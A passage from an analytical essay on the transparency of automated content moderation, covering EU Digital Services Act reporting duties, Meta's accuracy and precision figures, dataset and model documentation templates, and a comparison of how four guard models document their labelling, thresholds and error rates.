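**Article 15** requires regular public reports. A provider that uses automated means to moderate content has to describe them, state their precise purposes, give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and list any safeguards. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

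Article 17 requires a provider that restricts a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. The provider must name the rule or law, explain why the content breaks it, give the facts behind the decision, and disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to make them.

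For the writer of the workplace post, this is a real improvement over no explanation. They would learn that software removed the post under the hate speech rule, and could insist on a process that involves people. But the Act doesn't require the statement to include the score, the threshold or the guidelines that annotators followed, so the writer still wouldn't know how the classifier came to treat a quotation as a violation.

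The law also exempts small sites from some duties. Article 15 does not apply to micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, and Article 20 has a similar exemption. A small forum for workers would therefore have to give the writer reasons but would not need a formal complaints system.

A company that breaks these duties can owe compensation. The *Digital Services Act* says in its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, that providers should be liable for damage they cause by breaching its obligations, and that people should be able to complain to the national regulator where they live. Neither recital makes a wrong block unlawful in itself, so the writer would have a stronger case against a platform that gave no reasons than against one that gave clear reasons for a bad decision.

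### Accuracy according to whom?

The Act doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the term is vague and that the Act doesn't specify which labels to measure it against. The paper argues that platforms should report precision and recall instead, since literal accuracy means little when harm is rare.

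The Commission later moved in that direction. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring moderation quality, quotes the reporting rules adopted in 2024, which require platforms to report "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and to describe how they calculated the figures.

The wording is odd, because recall also depends on the harmful posts that are still up. A platform would have to sample what it left online and have someone label it, but the rules don't specify who. A company could presumably comply by explaining that its own trained reviewers had applied its own policies. The precision figure would then measure how closely the software matches the company's own judgments.

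*Accounting for Trust and Safety* asks whether the law requires any provider to declare a target independent of its operational counts. Without an independent target, a company can change its target and its results together.

### What Facebook reported

Facebook's report for January to June 2025, the last period before platforms had to collect data under the new rules, shows how much room the old wording left. In the EU, the platform removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content, 19.3 million of them (81%) automatically. Its indicator of accuracy was the "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically restricted items that it later restored:

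| Content | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram combined | 4.1% |
| Facebook, Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Facebook, English | 10.7% |
| Facebook, German | 18.5% |
| Facebook, Italian | 23.1% |
| Facebook, Maltese | 24.7% |

The overall rate, 4.1%, is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The language figures cover only ordinary content on Facebook, while the overall figure seems to include other kinds of automated action. If it includes closed accounts, they could explain most of the gap, because Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the same period and the company restored few of them. A reader who saw only the overall rate would think the software treats posts in Italian much better than it does.

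Meta acknowledges that some of the content it restores was not removed in error and that it doesn't restore everything it removed in error. The second problem is more serious. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If a fifth of the wronged writers complain and reviewers side with 80% of those, the platform restores 160 posts and reports an overturn rate of 1.6%. If the process becomes harder and only one in twenty complains, the rate falls to 0.4%, although the software makes just as many mistakes. Employees told the Guardian that mistakes had become harder to fix, which would lower this rate and make the software look more accurate.

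Complaints also succeed at very different rates. Facebook restored 218,366 items after 396,344 complaints about removals for nudity and sexual activity, or 55%. For hateful conduct it restored 22,804 after 197,216 complaints, or 12%. These percentages are approximate because some restorations relate to complaints from an earlier period. I doubt the software is better at recognising hate than nudity. Reviewers may instead apply the hate policy as strictly as the software does. When a writer thinks a rule is wrong and the reviewer thinks it was applied correctly, the post stays down and the removal counts as accurate in the statistics.

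Half of all complaints on Facebook and Instagram got a decision within 0.9 hours, which is good for someone who needs their post back. The report doesn't give the time a person spent on each complaint, or how often the reviewer could see the software's verdict before deciding. Both would help show whether the supervision that Article 20 requires is substantial.

### When the labels change

Meta also publishes a global estimate of precision. *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of removed content against the company's policies. Two people may check the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. By the company's own standard, about one removal in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was wrong.

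This is better than an overturn rate because it doesn't depend on who complains, but the company can still choose how to present it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which first released the figures, said both that about one in ten removals was an error and that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly. Even a share as small as 0.1% can mean many errors, because the total was hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

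The same report shows how much the measurements depend on the labellers. The measured share of views or content involving nudity and graphic violence had risen on both platforms, as had bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples and may well have made the labels more accurate. In its next report, Meta gave the same explanation for nudity on Instagram, where the estimate rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

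In March 2026, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, and that its next reports would reflect this. In its next report, Meta said that nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% because language models had closed gaps in enforcement. That may be true, but if similar models remove the content and then help estimate how much is left, they could miss the same pictures both times. Critics found a version of this circularity in the use of Perspective. The report's summary doesn't separate the effects of better enforcement from those of the new way of measuring.

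Outside auditors don't necessarily settle this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which concluded that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated" according to the specified criteria. The assessment helps protect against invented numbers, but it doesn't evaluate whether the criteria were good.

### Guard models around chatbots

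The Digital Services Act covers intermediaries, which carry or store information that users provide, and it defines content moderation as dealing with users' material. It therefore covers a classifier that checks Facebook posts, through the duties of the platform that runs it. The definition is a poor fit when the same classifier checks a chatbot's replies, because the company's own software produces them rather than another user.

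Some cases are borderline, because users provide their prompts and some chatbots search the web or let people publish conversations, which makes them look more like the services the Act was written for. But if a school's homework chatbot refuses a student's question about self-harm, the student probably has no right under these three articles to a statement of reasons or a complaint. The company that sold the guard model to the school doesn't become a platform by selling it, so Article 15 doesn't require it to publish the model's error rate.

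### The Oversight Board and the EFF

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, has begun to examine the use of language models. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's response to the March announcement, calls for regular audits based on actual performance and says that independent, transparent oversight is necessary whether people or AI do the moderating.

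The Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry on October 1 with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board expects language models to reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages that companies have neglected. It also worries about bias, invented reasoning, failures to recognize sarcasm and coded language, and how the systems will behave in a crisis. It asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems.

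Those are sensible questions, but a comparison with human reviewers needs a standard of correctness, and none of the questions is about who should set it. The Board is unusually well placed to raise the issue because Meta has given it early access to the new system. That access is confidential, so the public will have to rely on what the Board chooses to report. The Board's influence is also limited. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, so the 80% may include changes it has only agreed to explore.

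The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has had to adjust its position on automated moderation. In April 2020, when the pandemic sent moderators home, it argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) revisit that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. As the title indicates, they no longer expect it to be temporary. In a second article, they argue that accountability has to catch up, and they make recommendations for companies and policymakers.

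York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, begin with documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which contained an error rate for the company's terrorism classifiers. Press reports at the time said the software had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time, which presumably means that 77% of the deleted posts were non-violent. The reports that the Digital Services Act now requires might not reveal a similar problem today, because they break accuracy down by official EU language and Arabic isn't one.

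## Can datasheets and model cards reveal the choices?

European law requires platforms to publish some facts about their moderation, but it requires little of a company that only supplies the classifier. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents that such a company could publish with its data and models. A good one would let the volunteers who run a workers' forum find out how a classifier treats quoted slurs before they switch it on.

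### What the templates ask

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documents for machine learning datasets. Each datasheet answers a long list of questions, and several of the answers would expose value judgments. The team has to name its funders, state who collected the data and what it paid them, explain whether the sample is representative, and describe anything about the labelling that could lead to unfair treatment of a group.

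The questions about labels are less detailed. Gebru and colleagues ask whether each item has a label, whether the team did any labelling and whether it kept the "raw" data. They don't ask for the labelling guidelines, how often annotators disagreed or how the team merged their answers. A team that kept the original posts but threw away the individual annotators' labels could truthfully answer that it kept the raw data.

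In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) focus on the people behind a dataset. A data statement describes whose language the dataset contains, who annotated it and who wrote the annotation guidelines. For annotators and guideline writers, it covers age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training.

One of their examples is a public collection of about 19,000 tweets with hate speech labels. Its creators found their first search terms by asking feminist Facebook groups. They recruited 16 expert annotators for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism, racism and other kinds of discrimination combine. Thirteen were women, 11 were white Europeans and only one was a native speaker of English, the language of the tweets. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking show.

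Anyone considering training a forum's classifier on these tweets can see that they are an odd fit. Readers can also see whose judgment the labels reflect, whether or not they share the annotators' politics. But they can't find out what the annotators were supposed to do with a quoted slur, because a data statement doesn't cover the annotators' instructions, how often they agreed, or how their labels were merged. Bender and Friedman note that papers presenting new datasets usually discuss the annotation process carefully anyway, but this is less likely to help when a company never publishes a paper.

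A model card is a document of one or two pages on what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) ask developers to give the decision threshold and explain why they chose it, ideally with a slider that shows the results at other thresholds. They also ask which kind of error the developers prioritised and why. They point out that in surveillance, the people watching may want few missed detections, while the people being watched may want few false detections.

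Mitchell and colleagues ask for error rates by group and by combinations of groups. They illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were all men. In the same way, a classifier could have acceptable error rates for women and for Black people but still wrongly block far too many posts by Black women.

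Mitchell and colleagues refer readers to the dataset's own documentation, citing datasheets and data statements, for the annotators' instructions and how far the annotators agreed. But neither template calls for the instructions or the level of agreement. A company could complete a model card, a datasheet and a data statement without publishing the sentence in its guidelines that determined what happened to the post about the shift manager's slur.

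*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) fills much of this gap. Its questions cover the precise instructions given to annotators, the reasons for the wording and the team's assumptions about annotators. They also cover which perspectives the team privileged, which it screened out as harmful, what it learned about disagreement and how it turned individual answers into final labels.

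Their worked example is a hypothetical set of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. The team building it favours annotators who have experienced online harassment. It also tries to exclude people who take part in hateful communities, by picking several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and rejecting any annotator who disagrees. It expects the remaining annotators to find more tweets toxic than other people might. A reader who thinks this selection biases the panel can argue so using only the document.

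Díaz and colleagues also ask about pay and how annotators could raise questions, both of which can affect the labels. According to research they review, 94% of crowd workers have had work rejected or gone unpaid, and workers facing an ambiguous task tend to guess what the client wants. An annotator worried about losing pay may mark a quoted slur as hateful because that seems the safer guess.

The four templates complement each other, but they still leave a gap:

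| Choice | Datasheet | Data statement | Model card | CrowdWorkSheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why these harm categories and not others | No | No | No | No |
| Exact labelling instructions | No | No | Left to data documents | Yes |
| Who labelled | Partly | Yes | Left to data documents | Yes |
| Disagreement and merging | No | No | Agreement left to data documents | Yes |
| Mix of examples | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
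| Threshold, and which mistake is worse | No | No | Yes | No |
| Errors by group | No | No | Yes | No |
| Changes between versions | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

A conscientious team might explain its harm categories when it describes the purpose of its dataset. But no question in any of the four would require the team to disclose that it had considered a category, such as defamation, and left it out.

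### What a classifier's documentation would have to state

The choices that can change a verdict fall under eight headings. Here is how a provider might fill them in for an invented classifier that the workers' forum is thinking of using:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy | Four members of our policy team wrote the list. They left out defamation because the model can't check facts. |
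| Labelling guidelines | The full text and a picture of the form are attached. Quoting a slur to report or criticise its use is acceptable. |
| Annotators | Sixty contractors in Ireland and Kenya, paid by the hour. Nine belong to groups that the slurs in our data target. |
| Disagreement and merging | Three people labelled each post, and the majority decided. They split on 11% of all posts and 38% of posts that quote a slur. The individual labels are available. |
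| Training balance | Two acceptable posts for each harmful one. Of 300 posts that quote a slur, 240 are acceptable. |
| Threshold and costs | 0.8, because we consider a wrong block four times as bad as a missed harm. |
| Errors by group | We wrongly block 2% of acceptable posts in standard English and 5% in African American English. |
| Versions | Version 3 allows quoted slurs. It changed 6% of our verdicts on a fixed set of 10,000 posts. |

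A volunteer could read this in a couple of minutes and learn that the workplace post, with its score of 0.6, would stay up. They would also learn that the annotators often disagreed about such posts, which is a good reason to send them to a moderator, and that members who write in African American English would lose more than twice as large a share of their acceptable posts as other members would.

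The second item includes the form because, in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, changing only its layout changed how often annotators chose "hate speech". If a language model did the labelling, the third item would have to include the model's name and prompt. The provider of a service that returns only scores could leave the sixth item to the customer, who would then have to publish it.

### How four guard models compare

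The next table gives my reading, in December 2026, of public documents for four guard models. For Llama Guard 4, I used Meta's developer guide and project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card. For ShieldGemma, I used the September 2024 version of Google's model page, and for Qwen3Guard, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. For gpt-oss-safeguard, I used OpenAI's announcement, short model card and *Technical Report*.

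"Stated" would mean that a reader could answer the question fully, and "partly" that the documents give some of the answer.

| Item | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the taxonomy, and what they left out | Partly | Absent | Absent | Customer's choice |
| Full labelling guidelines | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Who labelled | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
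| Disagreement and merging | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Training balance | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Threshold and cost ratio | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Errors by group | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Log of versions | Partly | First release | First release | First release |

None of the four fully states any item on the list. The list is demanding, and none of these companies promised to meet it. The comparison is also harsher on ShieldGemma than on the others, because Google's page refers readers to a separate technical report for details of the data, and "absent" in ShieldGemma's column means only absent from the page.

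Meta is fairly open about how Llama Guard 4's performance differs between English and other languages. In Meta's tests on chatbot replies, the model caught 69% of harmful replies in English but an average of only 43% in seven other languages. It also wrongly flagged fewer acceptable replies in those languages, 3% compared with 11% in English. The classifier is therefore more permissive in those languages. The average covers Hindi, Thai and five European languages, so the operators of a Hindi-language forum can't tell from it how well the model would work for their members.

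The card gives one training ratio, roughly three text-only examples for each example with images. It doesn't give the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, a ratio the Qwen Team found could change how permissive a model is.

Some of Llama Guard 4's value judgments may appear only in documents for older models, because Meta reused their training data. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the older image model learned to treat a reply as unsafe if it identified a real person from a picture. Llama Guard 4 trained on some of the same data, but its card doesn't mention this rule. Its privacy category covers only "sensitive, nonpublic personal information", which wouldn't obviously include naming a politician in a photograph. Bender and Friedman anticipated this problem and asked teams that build on existing datasets to attach the data statements for those datasets.

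Google's page for ShieldGemma contains two versions of the rule against hate. A sample prompt bans content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on eight characteristics, and doesn't mention slurs. The guideline further down the page gives racial slurs as an example of a violation and adds more characteristics, including age and veteran status. The workplace post would probably pass under the sample prompt but could fail under the guideline. Google warns on the same page that the model is highly sensitive to how a customer words the policy.

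Google reports ShieldGemma's results at "Optimal F1", which presumably means that it chose the best threshold separately for each test. If the scores are calibrated, that threshold is half the F1. The largest version had an F1 of 0.830 on Google's own prompts and 0.729 on ToxicChat:

0.830 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.42 and 0.729 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.36

A customer has to pick one threshold, and the page gives neither number. On fairness, Google says only that the models "met internal guidelines" and includes neither figures nor the guidelines.

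The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the most detail about how the data was labelled. The Qwen Team names two of the language models that labelled it and explains that the models voted. The report also gives each language's share of the training data, such as 26.64% for Chinese and 21.9% for English. But the team describes the human-labelled reference set only as "small" and doesn't say who labelled it.

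Only two of the ten tables of results in OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard measure how well the models classify content. The others mostly test the models as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. The bias test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. The larger model was 93% accurate on ambiguous questions, but it could score that highly and still flag far too many posts in African American English. OpenAI cautions that its language test, which uses general knowledge questions, doesn't directly assess classification.

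The classification tests compare the model's answers with "golden set labels", but OpenAI doesn't explain who assigned them. Customers control the policy, which is the most important document for this model, and can publish it.

### What happens in practice

Company lawyers and product teams influenced the templates. When Gebru and colleagues tested draft questions at two large American technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections. After advice from lawyers, the researchers also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A documentation template for classifiers would probably work better if it asked teams to report the threshold, and their reasons for choosing it, with the test results instead of under "Ethical considerations", where they can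 write something vague.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,111 model documents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most models with substantial downloads had model cards, but the cards varied a lot in how informative they were. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads.

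If the cards caused the rise, companies have a commercial reason to write them. But the rise doesn't show that anyone chose a more suitable model or a better threshold after reading a card. A detailed card may simply make a model look more professional, whatever choices it describes.

Newer work deals mostly with how companies report test results. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) introduces software that combines information about models, tests and results into one record, and applies it to 101,843 results for 5,816 models. The paper finds systematic gaps in reporting. Readers often can't compare results from different sources or trace a headline average back to its evidence.

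Better records of this kind would help readers notice that Qwen3Guard's headline average mixes two modes, but the records would show how each test's builders labelled a quoted slur only if the test's own documentation did.

### If hardly anyone reads them

Most people whose posts a classifier checks will never open its model card. OpenAI states on gpt-oss-safeguard's short card that the model's raw reasoning is meant for developers and safety staff, not general users.

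But one careful reader can get a model card improved for everyone. In *Policy rules definition*, on Hugging Face, AmenRa pointed out that Google had published only the hate speech rule for ShieldGemma, although the model covers four kinds of harm. Ryan Mullins, one of the model's authors, thanked AmenRa and added the missing rules to the cards for all three sizes, where every later user could read them. Few people read a company's accounts either, but the analysts and journalists who do can alert everyone else.

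Shorter versions would help too. Bender and Friedman propose a summary of 60 to 100 words with a link to the full statement, and *Evaluation Cards* presents its records differently to researchers than to other readers. For someone whose post was deleted, the most useful version would be one sentence in the removal notice, such as "Our annotators counted any slur as hate, even in a quotation."

### Disclosure without power

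Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that transparency achieves little if the people who see a problem can't make anyone fix it. Transparency may even help a company defend a bad rule. If the forum's provider publishes its decision to treat every slur as hate, it can answer the writer's complaint by saying that the rule was already public and the forum had accepted it. The writer then knows why the post disappeared, but knowing this doesn't help get it restored.

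This persuades me that disclosure isn't enough on its own, but not that it's a bad idea. The writer has a better chance of changing a rule that everyone can read than one that nobody outside the company has seen. Publishing a rule also doesn't necessarily make it look legitimate. In the survey by Gonçalves and colleagues, linking to a site's guidelines made the removal of a post seem less fair.

AmenRa got a quick result partly because the request took Google almost no work. A request to relabel thousands of posts would probably meet more resistance. Mitchell and colleagues include an address for questions and comments in their model card. A provider could go further by promising to answer objections publicly and to rerun its tests under a different definition when enough customers ask.

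### Honesty, secrecy and cost

A company can also complete every section of a model card misleadingly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness depends on its author's integrity, and that standards are unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. They recommend outside audits, deliberate attempts to break the model and better ways for users to report problems. For a classifier, the most useful check would be to give an auditor the labelled posts and the threshold, and see whether the auditor can reproduce the published error rates.

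Detailed rules can help people evade them. Someone who reads that quoted slurs are acceptable may put "as my manager would say" in front of an insult. A provider could reasonably keep lists of coded words and successful attacks private, as Cisco does with its definitions of harm, and perhaps show them only to auditors. But a harasser gains much less from knowing that annotators disagreed about 38% of quoted slurs, or that the classifier makes more mistakes in one dialect than another.

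Publishing the threshold is riskier if users can also see their posts' scores, because they can then reword a post until it scores just below the threshold. If a hosted service hides its scores, knowing that the threshold is 0.8 helps users much less. Anyone can run a downloadable guard model on their own computer and test as many versions of an insult as they like, so its maker gains little by hiding the recommended threshold.

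Documentation also takes time, and Gebru and colleagues warn that it can expose a company to legal risk. Bender and Friedman imagined how making it compulsory might go wrong. In their scenario, an association of language researchers proposes compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopts a strict standard in 2028. Its conferences reject papers with incomplete statements, and soon fewer papers from under-represented regions appear. Other researchers reuse old datasets instead of building new ones, because they can copy the existing statements. For classifiers, reusing old datasets would keep old definitions of harm in use for longer.

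This is a serious concern for small research groups, but less so for a company that trains a guard model on more than a million examples, as the Qwen Team did. Such a company already has its guidelines, individual labels and threshold on file. Most of the extra work would be measuring errors by group and explaining the company's choices, and customers would benefit from both.

### Assumptions nobody notices

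Díaz and colleagues ask teams to list their assumptions about annotators, but a team can list only the ones it recognises. The team in their example states its assumption that careless answers are random, so readers can test it. The assumption could be wrong, since careless annotators might all click the first option, or mark every post with a slur as toxic because that takes the least thought.

Asking who wrote the guidelines can also help. If a data statement shows that everyone who drafted the hate policy was a university graduate from the same country, a reader may think to check how the policy treats insults about class or accent, even if the drafters never considered them.

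Original materials often reveal more than a description of them, as the mismatch between Jigsaw's two definitions of toxicity showed. A provider should publish the form annotators filled in, the full guidelines and, where privacy allows, each annotator's labels. Outsiders could then merge the labels under a different rule and see which posts would be classified differently.
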